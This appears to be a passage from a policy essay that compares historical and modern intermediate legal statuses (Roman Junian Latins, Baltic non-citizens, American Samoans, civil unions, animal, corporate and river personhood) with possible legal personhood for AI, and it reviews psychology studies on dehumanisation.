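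The Swedish political scientist Tomas Hammar revived the word "denizen" in *Democracy and the Nation State* (1990) for immigrants who had settled in Western Europe without becoming citizens. He saw a conflict between democracy, which rests on general suffrage, and the system of nation-states, which reserves politics for citizens. Sweden had already adopted a partial compromise in 1976, when it began letting foreign residents vote in local elections.

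Four years later the sociologist Yasemin Soysal went further in *Limits of Citizenship*, a study of guest workers in six European countries. She argued that human rights were replacing nationality as the basis of membership. On this view, a Turkish worker in Germany had a pension and access to the courts because she was a person, and German citizenship would add less and less to her rights.

Bauböck (1997), in *Dynamics of inclusion in liberal citizenship*, instead traces the same rights to immigrants' place in the host society and to their original citizenship, which still gives them diplomatic protection and a country to return to. He also warns that most Western democracies can take such rights back relatively easily when the economy or the voters' mood changes.

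In 1996 the US Congress cut most permanent residents off from food stamps and from cash payments for poor people who are old or disabled, including many who were already receiving them. It restored some of these benefits over the next six years. Another law that year expanded the list of crimes for which permanent residents could be deported, and it applied to crimes committed before it passed. In Europe, governments later tied long-term residence and some benefits to language and integration courses. In a later essay, *Postnational Citizenship*, Soysal reads these policies as demands on individuals rather than a return to nationalism, but concedes that postnational rights are "subject to retraction and negation".

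For citizens, the American record is more reassuring. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that Congress regularly makes rules for foreigners "that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens", and the deportation rules did not extend to citizens. The 1996 welfare law cut foreigners' benefits and also limited most citizens' cash aid to five years. But Congress imposed both sets of cuts at once, and nothing suggests that it tried them on foreigners first.

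### Freed slaves who died as slaves

Rome had an intermediate status that lasted even longer than denization. Under laws from the time of the emperor Augustus, a freed slave could become a Roman citizen only if the slave was over thirty, the owner held full legal title, and the freeing was formal, which meant before a magistrate, at a census or in a will. Anyone who missed a condition became a Junian Latin, free but not a citizen. This happened, for example, to a slave whose owner freed him by telling a group of friends. López Barja, Masi Doria and Roth (2023), in *Junian Latinity in the Roman Empire*, point out that such people had previously remained slaves in law, so the new status was an improvement.

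While alive, a Junian Latin had the same rights as a freed citizen and could trade and own property, but he could not make a will. When he died, everything he owned went to his former owner, as if it had been a slave's peculium, the property a slave held with his owner's permission. Former owners could pass this claim on to others. Valerius Paulinus left his rights over all his Latins to the writer Pliny the Younger instead of to his own son.

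Latins could become citizens in many ways. Their former owner could free them a second time, formally, or a couple could present a one-year-old child to the authorities. Men could also serve in Rome's fire brigade, ship grain to the city or build a house there, which gave emperors labour and investment. Some historians think owners used the promise of a second freeing to keep former slaves obedient.

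People also moved down from citizenship. A law of Constantine deals with freed slaves who had been citizens until the authorities reduced them to Latins as a punishment. Their property then went to the former owner or his family. The intermediate status therefore spread to some citizens, but only to those who had once been slaves.

Nobody knows how many Junian Latins there were. Myles Lavan, quoted in López Barja de Quiroga (2018), finds "considerable uncertainty" about both the share of freed slaves who became Latins and the share of those Latins who later became citizens. Constantine let owners free slaves in church with full citizenship, which probably made Latin status less important, and Justinian abolished it in 531, after more than five centuries. In that time Roman citizens became much less equal to one another, as the split between higher-ranking *honestiores* and lower-ranking *humiliores*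 shows, but Latin status does not seem to have caused this.

The Junian rule is the closest human precedent for an AI system that can earn money but cannot decide who inherits it. If the AI translator kept its fees while it ran and its maker took the balance when it shut down, the maker would profit from shutting it down. A Roman patron similarly profited from his freedman's death, but killing a free man was a crime.

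### Latvia's and Estonia's non-citizens

When Latvia regained its independence in 1991, it restored citizenship to people who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants, whatever their ethnicity. People who had moved there under Soviet rule, most of them Russian speakers, lost their Soviet citizenship when the Soviet Union dissolved and did not automatically gain another. Many Latvians feared that these settlers would vote to bring the country closer to Moscow again. In 1995 parliament gave them a separate legal status, "non-citizen".

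Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes non-citizen status as temporary, but it is now 31 years old. Non-citizens may live in Latvia permanently and travel and return freely, but they cannot vote, join the civil service or hold posts connected with national security. They made up almost 30% of the population in 1996 and 8.7% at the beginning of 2026. BB.LV's *In Latvia, there are over 162 thousand non-citizens* (2026) gives the number as 162,682, about half of them in Riga.

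Only about 150,000 people have naturalised as Latvian citizens, so deaths and emigration explain much of the decline in the number of non-citizens. Some non-citizens could not pass the language exam or resented having to take it. Others had a reason not to naturalise, because from 2008 Russia let non-citizens visit without a visa, while Latvian citizens needed one. Since 2020 a child of two non-citizens has been a Latvian citizen from birth, unless the parents choose another country's citizenship. The class will therefore die out even if no more adults naturalise.

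Estonia has a similar group, officially people of "undetermined citizenship". They fell from about a third of the population in 1992 to around 5%. Unlike Latvia, Estonia let them vote in local elections. In March 2025 its parliament amended the constitution to end this after that October's elections. The main target was Russian citizens living in Estonia, but the change also took the vote from people with no citizenship. This is further evidence for Bauböck's warning, and it shows that a measure aimed at one group of non-members can extend to another.

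Citizens in both countries kept equal legal rights, but perhaps not equal influence. A Russian-speaking citizen in Riga has one vote like every other citizen, but many of the neighbours who might have supported the same party have none. Bertram expects the same effect when some workers are foreigners. The effect was probably large in the 1990s and has shrunk as fewer people hold the intermediate status.

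### American Samoa

The United States acquired American Samoa, a group of islands in the South Pacific, when its chiefs ceded it in 1900. People born there are American nationals but not citizens. They owe the country permanent allegiance, and many serve in its armed forces. They can live and work anywhere in the United States, but those who move to a state cannot vote, run for office or sit on a jury there unless they naturalise. Naturalising is easier for them than for foreigners.

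At first many American Samoans wanted citizenship. A commission recommended it after 1930 and the Senate agreed, but the House of Representatives did not. Opinion then seems to have shifted. The territory's leaders fear that full citizenship would expose rules like its land law to challenge under the Constitution. That law requires landowners to be at least half Samoan by descent, and extended families own more than 90% of the land.

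The courts have left the status in place. Three American Samoans living in Utah argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which grants citizenship to people born in the United States, already applied to them. A district court agreed in 2019, but the Tenth Circuit reversed its decision in *Fitisemanu v. United States* (2021). The lead opinion held that Congress should decide, and gave weight to the objections of the islands' elected government. It relied on the *Insular Cases*, early twentieth-century rulings on overseas territories that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, rested on openly racist assumptions. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court will not reconsider birthright citizenship for American Samoans* (2022) reported. The Court's birthright ruling of June 2026 did not help them either, and the National Constitution Center's *Supreme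 Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order* still lists children born in American Samoa among the exceptions to birthright citizenship.

People who do not understand the status can face criminal charges. Alaska charged Tupe Smith, who was born in American Samoa, with felonies for ticking a box that said she was a US citizen. A state appeals court threw out the charges, according to Fortune's *American Samoa is the only US territory without birthright citizenship* (2026). *Alaska drops voter misconduct cases against American Samoans* (Williams, 2026) reports that the court held that prosecutors must prove a defendant knowingly intended to break the law, and that the state then dropped its cases against 11 residents.

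This is the best example of containment among people. The status has lasted 126 years beneath a formally equal population, and nobody seems to have shown that it made mainland citizens less equal. But it applies to about 50,000 islanders who live roughly 2,500 miles south of Hawaii, and their own government defends it. Its support counts for less in the case of the Utah plaintiffs, who no longer live under its land rules and cannot vote in Utah.

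Citizens can lose rights by moving to an American territory, though. José Luis Vaello Madero received disability payments in New York and lost his right to them when he moved to Puerto Rico, whose people are citizens. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could exclude the island's residents from the programme. That rule did not come from the Samoans' status, but it illustrates the general risk that a lower tier defined by place will include any full member who moves there.

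### Two statuses that gave way

Britain abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies on 1 August 1834, but most of the freed slaves had to keep working for the same masters as "apprentices". Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week of unpaid labour until 1840, and domestic workers and others owed unpaid labour until 1838. Children under six became free at once, and adults could buy their freedom at a price set by valuers. The masters shared in the £20 million that Parliament paid to compensate slaveholders across the empire. Antigua and Bermuda freed everyone immediately, without an apprenticeship.

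Masters could no longer flog workers on their own authority, but they could send them to a magistrate, who could order it. James Williams, a young apprentice in Jamaica, said in a narrative published in 1837 that punishments had become worse since slavery ended. A master who would lose his workers in a few years had less reason to keep them healthy. British abolitionists circulated the narrative and organised mass petitions, and Parliament tightened the rules. Planters also expected trouble if domestic workers went free in 1838 while field workers had to wait until 1840. The colonial assemblies released both groups on 1 August 1838.

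Apprenticeship collapsed because it had powerful opponents in Britain and its timetable was hard to enforce. But the planters still wanted cheap labour, and indentured workers from India became the new lower tier. The first ships carrying these workers reached British Guiana in May 1838, three months before the apprentices went free, and recruitment for the colonies continued until 1917.

Civil unions disappeared more gently. In 1989, Denmark created the first national registered partnership for same-sex couples, with most of the rights of marriage. Many countries copied it. Sweden then opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2009, Denmark in 2012, England and Wales in 2014 and Germany in 2017.

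These couples had advantages that people in other lower tiers lacked. They could already vote, were full citizens except in marriage law, and had parents and siblings in the upper tier. Once civil unions carried nearly all the rights of marriage, opponents were mainly defending a name. Letting the couples marry took nothing material from anyone else.

The separate name still did some harm. A New Jersey state commission reported in 2008 that employers and hospitals often failed to treat civil unions as equal to marriage, although state law required them to. This is evidence that a separate status with matching rights may not be equal in practice, which is an important concern for proposals to give AI persons different but equal rights.

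Civil unions did not always merge into marriage. Italy created them in 2016 and still does not let same-sex couples marry. France's civil partnership has been open to both same-sex and different-sex couples since it began in 1999, and the great majority of couples who now choose it are different-sex. It survived as an alternative to marriage after same-sex couples gained the right to marry.

### Why democracies create partial statuses

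The political scientist Elizabeth Cohen argues in *Semi-Citizenship in Democratic Politics* (2009) that partial statuses are a normal product of democracy. She regards citizenship as a bundle of rights that a state can separate, much as Kurki regards legal personhood. Democracies have several conflicting principles. Liberals want the law to protect everyone it governs, democrats want members to decide who belongs, and officials want categories they can administer. Lawmakers often settle such conflicts by granting some rights and withholding others. Children, convicted criminals, permanent residents and people in overseas territories therefore become semi-citizens, for different reasons.

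Cohen's account fits most of these cases. Latvia's leaders, for example, wanted to protect the Soviet-era settlers without letting them decide the new state's future. A legislature divided over AI could reach a similar compromise, because people who disagree about whether the translator is a person may still agree that it should be able to pay damages.

If she is right, the system already includes people who are neither full members nor outsiders, so an intermediate status for AI would not be the first. But many of her semi-citizens, such as children, are in what Waldron would call a condition, which they can leave. An AI system could not leave its status, so how common semi-citizenship is among humans is weak evidence about whether a permanent version would be safe.

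### Comparing the cases

| Status | Dates | Could members leave? | Did children inherit it? | Path up? | Could full members fall into it? | Who profited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English denizens | 1380s–1873 | yes | no, if born in England | yes, by act of Parliament | no | the denizens, and the Crown through higher duties |
| Permanent residents | mostly 20th century to now | yes | depends on the country | usually | rarely, after losing citizenship | the residents and their employers |
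| Junian Latins | Augustus to 531 | partly: the owner's claim remained | partly: the owner had no claim on freeborn children | yes, several | yes, freed citizens as a punishment | former owners |
| Latvian non-citizens | 1995 to now | yes | yes, until 2020 | yes, by exam | no | citizens competing for votes and state jobs |
| Estonians of undetermined citizenship | 1992 to now | yes | mostly, until 2016 | yes, by exam | no | citizens competing for votes and state jobs |
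| American Samoans | 1900 to now | yes | yes, if born there | yes, after moving to a state | no | the US Navy at first; families with communal land |
| Colonial apprentices | 1834–1838 | no | no | yes, by purchase or waiting | no | former owners |
| Civil unions | 1989 to now; replaced by marriage in many countries | yes | does not apply | only once the law opened marriage | only by choice | the couples, and politicians who wanted a compromise |

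American Samoa shows that an intermediate status can stay contained for a long time, so such statuses do not always spread. Denization and Junian Latinity lasted much longer, but in societies that already ranked their free members. Of the statuses that existed beneath formally equal citizens, none has yet lasted 130 years.

An intermediate status can last even when its members have a way to gain full status. Most of the statuses that lasted let people leave one at a time, which may have helped them last, because the members with the most money or ambition could leave without challenging the rules. Similarly, a legislature that let a few outstanding AI systems apply for full membership might make the lower status more stable for the rest.

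The table cannot show how often lower tiers stay contained. Its cases were chosen because historians and courts wrote about them, and a status that failed within a few years is less likely to have left a record. Several entries also depend on judgement, especially those in the column on who profited.

Former owners kept a financial claim on only two of these groups, the Junian Latins and the apprentices, and those two had the harshest terms. Junian Latin status lasted for five centuries and apprenticeship for four years, so the claim did not determine how long a status survived. An AI system whose maker could still collect its earnings would belong with these two groups, however many other rights it had.

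## What do the legal statuses of animals, corporations and rivers show?

A government can move a citizen into a lower class of humans, but it cannot turn a person into an animal, a corporation or a river. Nor could it turn a person into a machine, so the legal statuses of these non-humans are a good test of whether limiting a status to non-humans is enough to protect humans.

### Animals that are not things

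In 1988 Austria added a section to its civil code under which animals "are not things", although the rules about things still apply to them unless another law provides otherwise (translated in Global Animal Law's *Animal laws at national level*). Germany followed in 1990 and Switzerland in 2003. France in 2015 and Spain in 2021 went a little further and described animals as living beings that can feel. Aiwanger (2026), in *Animal Rights Law*, counts 18 states with a clause of this kind.

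People in these countries still own, sell and slaughter animals, and many lawyers call the clauses symbolic. Bernet Kempers (2021), in *Neither persons nor things*, compared court decisions in Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to see whether judges nevertheless treat animals differently from other goods. They sometimes do, in three kinds of dispute:

- **Divorce.** A court in Versailles gave a dog to the husband in 2011 because he had a garden. In 2019 an Antwerp court let someone who owned no share in two dogs have one of them for at least a week every two months.
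- **Injury.** A Munich court accepted a bill of €2,200 for treating a dog that had cost €175. If the dog had died, its owner could have claimed little more than its market value, so a careless driver may owe less for killing a pet than for wounding it.
- **Debt.** German creditors normally cannot seize pets, but in 2007 a Berlin court let them take a debtor's koi carp and parrots, which were her only valuable possessions.

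Many of these decisions came before the country changed its code, so Bernet Kempers thinks the clauses mostly made an existing trend explicit. Switzerland and Spain changed more by statute. Swiss courts award a disputed pet to whoever can offer it better living conditions, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *The status of animals*. Divorcing couples in Spain must agree where a pet will live and who will pay for it, as A-LAW's *From Property to Sentient Beings* explains. But the change has limits even for pets. In 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that an animal lost by an airline counted as luggage, which capped the compensation.

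Judges in these cases were careful to distinguish animals from people. German, Dutch and French courts refused to apply child visitation rules to pets, and a court in Wiesbaden explained in 2011 that the German clause did not make animals equal to humans. In the 38 years since Austria's reform, nobody seems to have shown that such a clause lowered any human's standing. These clauses are a fairly easy test for equal human status, though, because animals gained so little from them.

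### Chimpanzees and an elephant in court

Some American lawyers have asked for much more. In 2013 a charity called the Nonhuman Rights Project began petitioning New York judges for writs of habeas corpus on behalf of captive chimpanzees. A judge uses this writ to decide whether someone's detention is lawful. In 2014 an appeal court rejected the petition for a chimpanzee called Tommy on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The charity's lawyer, Wise, called this ground unprecedented in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*. The following year, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, another judge held that the ruling bound her in the case of two more chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo.

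A rule that only those who can bear duties may have rights could deny rights to babies and people with dementia. New York's highest court avoided that result in 2022, when it denied habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) applied the test to whole species. Humans as a species can accept duties, and the writ protects them "because they are humans", even if an individual cannot bear duties.

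DiFiore also feared that if Happy could use the writ, courts would face a flood of petitions for dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, which would threaten farming, medical research and the keeping of pets. A judge could limit the writ to animals that passed a test of intelligence, but DiFiore pointed out that courts cannot use such a test on humans. She thought that letting judges interpret science to decide who deserves liberty would have dangerous consequences far beyond zoos.

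Two judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, dissented. Wilson replied that children and profoundly disabled adults have rights without duties because society wants them to. Earlier judges had used the writ to free slaves, whom the law classed as property, and wives whose husbands controlled them. No flood of releases followed, and in the year after an English ruling freed James Somerset in 1772, only two more slaves gained their freedom during such proceedings. Wilson would have let a trial judge weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the value of keeping her, while Rivera would have opened the writ to any autonomous animal. DiFiore called the comparison between an elephant and enslaved people or abused women and children "odious".

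Wilson began his dissent with an episode that counts against relying only on a line between humans and other kinds of beings. In 1906 the same zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, behind iron bars in its monkey house. No law had classed him as an animal. The zoo had the cage because of the low status of apes, and it put him there because of his race. Many white New Yorkers ranked his race so low that the exhibit doubled attendance, and it took protests by black ministers to get him out.

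Petitions on behalf of animals have continued to fail. In July 2026, Michigan's supreme court refused to hear an appeal on behalf of a group of chimpanzees (Pluta (2026), *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). In October, a Pennsylvania court rejected a petition for five elephants, writing that "Chattels [movable property] have no right to the Great Writ [habeas corpus]" (Kunselman (2026), *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*). Hawaii's supreme court heard arguments about two more elephants in November (blooloop (2026), *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*).

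### Down the slope on purpose

In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts the outcome that the slippery-slope argument warns against. He would treat even insects and some future AI systems as legal persons, because we cannot rule out that they deserve it.

Sebo supports this with a deliberately sceptical calculation. He assumes a one in four chance that only members of our species can be persons. He divides the remaining three-quarters equally among strict and lenient versions of three other theories, which base personhood on contracts, communities or capacities, so each of the six versions has a one in eight chance of being right. He also assumes that insects and AI systems have no chance of qualifying under the strict versions, and only a one in eight chance under each lenient one. The overall chance that they are persons is still 3 ×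 1/8 × 1/8, or about 5%, which he thinks is too high to ignore.

He doubts the result would be chaos. Adults and children are both legal persons, yet nobody makes children pay taxes. Insects could have fewer and weaker rights than humans do, and a judge could hear the claims of billions of them in one class action.

Sebo is wary of a middle category between persons and things because, like McMahan, he doubts that any criterion could include every human and exclude every animal. His own criterion protects all humans because it is set low, at about the level of an ant. But he allows that a human may have a stronger right not to suffer than a mouse has, because the human can suffer more. The same reasoning could give one human a stronger right than another, so he needs a further rule that basic rights are equally strong for all humans.

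### Pigeons as denizens

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka base an animal's political status on its relationship to human society rather than on a ranking of minds. Domesticated animals, bred to depend on people, would be citizens with human representatives. Animals in the wilderness would form sovereign communities that humans leave alone. Pigeons, squirrels and urban foxes, which live among people but belong to no one, would be denizens.

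A pigeon with denizen status could stay in town without anyone killing it or driving it out. Residents would not owe it food, medicine or protection from hawks, and they could demand little of it in return. They could still seal their bins to discourage more pigeons from coming.

Donaldson and Kymlicka know that human denizens have often suffered contempt and exploitation, so they attach three safeguards to the status. Denizens must have secure residence. If they receive fewer benefits, they must also owe fewer duties. And the state must act to prevent their different status from marking them as inferior. These would be sensible conditions for any intermediate status, but no country has tried the scheme, and animals such as pigeons could not complain if people ignored the safeguards.

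Denizenship fits animals that do better at a distance from people. A firm built the AI translator to deal with people all day, so it is more like a sheepdog than a pigeon. If it had interests of its own, Donaldson and Kymlicka's reasoning would point towards citizenship.

### How companies acquired rights

American legislatures chartered their first business corporations for limited purposes, such as running a bridge or a canal. In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being with only the properties its charter gave it.

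The main change came from a tax dispute. California let most landowners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific Railroad objected that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws, and that a company is a person. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroad on the narrower question of who could assess its fences. But the court reporter added a note that the Chief Justice had announced before argument, without giving reasons, that all the justices believed the Equal Protection Clause covered corporations.

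Two years later the Court gave a reason: corporations are "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". DiFiore cited the same decision to explain why a company can be a legal person but an elephant cannot.

Once one constitutional clause covered companies, their lawyers could argue that others should too. In 1906 the Supreme Court protected companies from unreasonable searches but denied them the right against self-incrimination. In 1978 it let them spend money on referendum campaigns. In *Citizens United* (2010) it held, by five votes to four, that the government may not limit companies' independent spending on elections. In *Hobby Lobby* (2014), also by five votes to four, it let a family-owned chain of craft shops leave certain contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance, but that decision rested on a religious freedom statute rather than the Constitution.

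Others have extended the analogy beyond companies. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that the law professor Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that trees and rivers could have standing in court, partly because trusts and corporations already did. Lawrence Solum later used Stone's question to ask whether an AI system could be a legal person, though he rejected the comparison with companies because companies still seem to need humans. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that nothing prevents the law from treating artificial agents as persons, since it already treats children, ships and corporations that way. Because each new candidate needs to resemble only the one before it, a series of these analogies can extend legal personhood to things very unlike humans.

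### Did corporate rights harm human equality?

Defenders of corporate rights say a company's rights belong to the people behind it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Hobby Lobby* that protecting the company's religious freedom protects the humans who own and control it. This is convincing in many cases. A newspaper's journalists would have little freedom if the company that prints their work had none. The NAACP, a civil rights group, is also a corporation, and in 1958 it won the right to keep its membership list from Alabama's government.

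It is less convincing when the people connected with a company disagree. Hobby Lobby's owners won an exemption, while employees who did not share their beliefs stood to lose insurance cover. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that owners who incorporate a business separate themselves from it and avoid personal liability for its debts, so they should not be able to treat their own beliefs as the company's.

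Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges while avoiding responsibility for harm. The legal historian Adam Winkler reports in *We the Corporations* (2018) that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 312 cases about the rights of corporations under the Fourteenth Amendment and 28 about the rights of black Americans, though Congress had written the amendment mainly for freed slaves. The difference shows who could afford to use the amendment, but it does not show that the companies' victories caused black people's defeats.

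Companies still cannot vote, and no court seems to have reasoned that because a company lacks some right, a human should lack it too. Any damage to equality comes from the advantage that corporate rights give owners. An executive can spend shareholders' money to influence an election, while a cashier can spend only her own. Corporate rights explain only part of this problem, because most of the money in the new campaign funds that appeared after 2010 came from wealthy individuals.

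### A river with two guardians

In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. This settled a claim that the river's Māori tribes had pursued since the 1870s. The statute treats the river as one living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its spiritual elements. Two guardians act for it, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. The government handed over its parts of the riverbed, paid the tribes NZ$80 million and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river. Existing private property rights continued.

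Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person must be an organisation of humans with duties concerning the river, not the river itself, because Parliament can create or abolish a fictional person but cannot abolish a river. The statute instead gives personhood to Te Awa Tupua and makes the guardians its representatives. Alexander and colleagues' reading still describes the practice well, because a river cannot instruct a lawyer and the guardians have to decide what is good for it.

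The settlement probably made New Zealanders more equal, because it gave the tribes back some authority over a river that the government had controlled without their consent. The choice of guardian matters for AI because, if the law let the translator's maker be its guardian, the maker would decide what counted as the translator's interests.

### Who could sue, and who gained?

Companies, animals and the Whanganui River all began as things or legal conveniences, but their rights grew very unevenly. Part of the explanation is money:

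| Claim | Who pursued it | Which humans stood to gain | Who stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxation for railways | the railways | shareholders | other taxpayers | accepted |
| Vet's bills above a pet's price | the owner | pet owners | whoever injured the pet | accepted |
| Personhood for the Whanganui | the tribes | the tribes | few people | accepted |
| Liberty for Happy | a charity | nobody, financially | zoos, and perhaps farmers and laboratories | rejected |

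The railways could pay for years of test cases, and a single victory could repay the cost. Happy the elephant depended on donors and on a charity that could sue in its own name because it is a corporation. Judges could also easily justify the companies' rights by pointing to the people behind them. Animals made the most progress in disputes where their interests matched their owners', such as when an owner wanted an operation for the animal. The new clauses changed very little where those interests conflicted, as in farming and research.

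Courts could have ruled differently, and two of New York's seven judges would have in Happy's case. But if the pattern holds, an AI system's rights will depend on whether they benefit the firm behind it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks the simplest route is through the rights that companies already have. In 2024 a teenager's parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI after his suicide. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In 2025 the judge was not ready to accept that the chatbot's output was speech, but the argument shows how a firm could benefit from rights for its product. A ban on AI personhood like Tennessee's would not block this argument, because the company is already a legal person.

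Rights to speak and trade, and liability for accidents, would therefore probably grow as corporate rights did, since they would save firms money. A right for the translator to keep its earnings, or not to be deleted, would work against its maker's interests, and in seeking such a right the translator would start in Happy's position. Unlike Happy, it could write its own petition and, if its maker did not control its bank account, hire a lawyer. It would also pass DiFiore's test of bearing duties, which Happy failed, but it would fail her other test, which is being human.

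## Does the way people treat lower-status minds affect how they treat each other?

Giving AI systems a separate legal status can't stop people from carrying habits they form with machines into their dealings with one another. Thomas Jefferson, who owned several hundred slaves, saw this danger in slavery. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the 1780s, he argued that slavery taught owners to be tyrants. He wrote that a child watched his father rage at a slave, copied him with the slave children, and practised tyranny every day as he grew up.

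Immanuel Kant taught that people owe animals nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with humans. This argument would apply to AI systems even if none of them is a mind, because it concerns the harm cruelty does to the person who is cruel. It also applies under any legal status, including property.

But Edmund Morgan argued that in Jefferson's own Virginia, planters who ruled slaves at home came to treat poorer white men as political equals. A master may learn to command some people and still respect others. Psychologists have tested whether people's attitudes toward lower-status minds stay separate from their attitudes toward each other, first with animals and more recently with robots and chatbots.

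### Does looking down on animals worsen prejudice?

Kymlicka (2017), in *Human rights without human supremacism*, argues that defending human rights by ranking humans above animals is politically self-defeating. Supporters of the ranking usually defend it as a strategy against dehumanisation. People who persecute a group often dehumanise it, usually without denying that its members are human. They see them as feeling fear and happiness, as animals do, but lacking guilt, curiosity or self-restraint, and conclude that only force can govern them. Supporters expect this thinking to lose its power if everyone agrees that all humans rank far above animals. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World* (2024), Kymlicka notes that the American civil rights movement relied heavily on this strategy.

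Kymlicka replies that the evidence points the other way. In experiments by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, participants who read a newspaper story with evidence that humans are superior to animals went on to express more prejudice against groups they did not belong to, such as immigrants. Those who read that animals share valued human traits and emotions became more willing to treat such groups as equals. Kymlicka doesn't give the size of the effect, so his summary doesn't show how much a change in attitudes to animals would matter outside the laboratory.

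If the same held for machines, it would weaken the hope that ranking machines below humans might revive a sense that all humans share the same rank. People who learned to look down on AI translators might also look down on immigrants more.

Pablo Gilabert accepts that human supremacy is a bad foundation for human rights, but defends the idea of dignity in *Inclusive Dignity*. He sees that dignity became linked to supremacy because an aristocrat had dignity only if a peasant lacked it, so giving every human a high rank seems to require ranking some other creature below them. Gilabert argues that dignity can instead rest on a comparison among a person's own traits. A woman's capacity to reason and act on conscience matters more than her class or nationality, whether or not anything ranks below her. An animal with the same capacity would also have dignity, without reducing hers.

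This shows that equality does not logically require a lower tier. But Gilabert admits that capacities come in degrees, which raises the familiar problem that humans could be ranked by them. He also leaves open the psychological question of whether people value their own rank less when others share it.

Later evidence makes Kymlicka's empirical claim less certain. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) described animals to adults and to children aged 5 to 12 as having feelings, intentions and beliefs (*Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*). Both adults and children then saw animals as more like humans, but neither became less willing to openly liken members of another human group to animals. Earlier work had found reductions in subtle dehumanisation, such as crediting outsiders with fewer refined emotions. The two findings are compatible, but open dehumanisation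 is the kind that researchers associate with hostility and discrimination, so it is more worrying for equal status.

Even attitudes towards animals can be hard to change. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis had 271 Americans read about the life and slaughter of a farmed pig. Some were asked to imagine how the pig felt, some were asked to stay objective, and the rest got no instructions. Imagining the pig's feelings made no overall difference to moral attitudes, and neither did taking an AI's perspective in a second experiment. If an exercise this brief does not change how people regard the pig, it is unlikely to change how they treat other humans.

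The largest survey on the question covers 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Jaeger, in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, found that people who were more prejudiced against human groups also believed more strongly in human supremacy. The link remained after he controlled for gender, education, religion and politics. Among 1,566 Dutch people, those who were more prejudiced also showed more pro-meat attitudes and behaviour.

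These correlations cannot show that contempt for animals causes contempt for people. Some people may like hierarchies, a trait psychologists call social dominance orientation, and rank both animals and immigrants low for that reason. If so, giving animals a higher legal status would not change their prejudice against immigrants. Similarly, people who want AI systems kept in a low tier might already have been less committed to human equality before the tier existed.

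### When machines seem to have feelings

Seeing animals as closer to humans may help people who face prejudice, but seeing machines that way may make everyone seem less human. Kim and McGill (2024) tested the possibility about machines in five main experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*. Each compared people who saw an AI system or robot presented as more emotional with people who saw one presented as less emotional.

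| Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | a robot dancing, or doing parkour | support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 451, half of them in this row | the same videos | dehumanisation of people in general, from 1 to 7 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| the other half | the same videos, plus a note that the robot has X-ray and infrared vision | the same | 2.83 | 3.16 |
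| 651, in three groups | an AI therapist, or an AI that diagnoses illness | the same | 3.12 | 2.92 |
| 280 | an article on AI's empathy, or on its lack of empathy | choice of an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| 331 | a customer service AI that adapts to moods, or one that writes summaries | donation of a 25-cent bonus to human staff's mental health | 37% | 50% |

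The harsh conditions in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Support for these conditions was low in both groups, but higher among people who had watched the robot dance.

Kim and McGill explain the results by assimilation, in which two things come to seem more alike. In the gift-card experiment, participants rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). After reading about AI's empathy, they placed AI at 41 instead of 27 and the person at 78 instead of 83.

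The robot with X-ray vision had the opposite effect. Its dancing version made humans seem more human than its parkour version did, apparently because the robot was so unlike a human that people contrasted humans with it. This gives some support to the idea that a clear difference between humans and machines protects human standing. But the robot differed from humans in its abilities, and nobody told participants that it ranked below them.

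The effects are small, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. Most of the experiments also lacked a neutral group, so an article about AI's lack of empathy might have raised people's opinion of humans while the other article did nothing. The therapy experiment is more informative because a third group read about a plain program that analyses surveys. That group's dehumanisation score was 2.86, close to the diagnostic AI group's score and below the therapist group's.

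Three supplementary experiments by the same team gave similar results. A separate paper, *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects*, reports four studies in which people who more readily attributed human qualities to objects also dehumanised other people more. This finding is correlational, so it supports the pattern but doesn't replicate the experiments.

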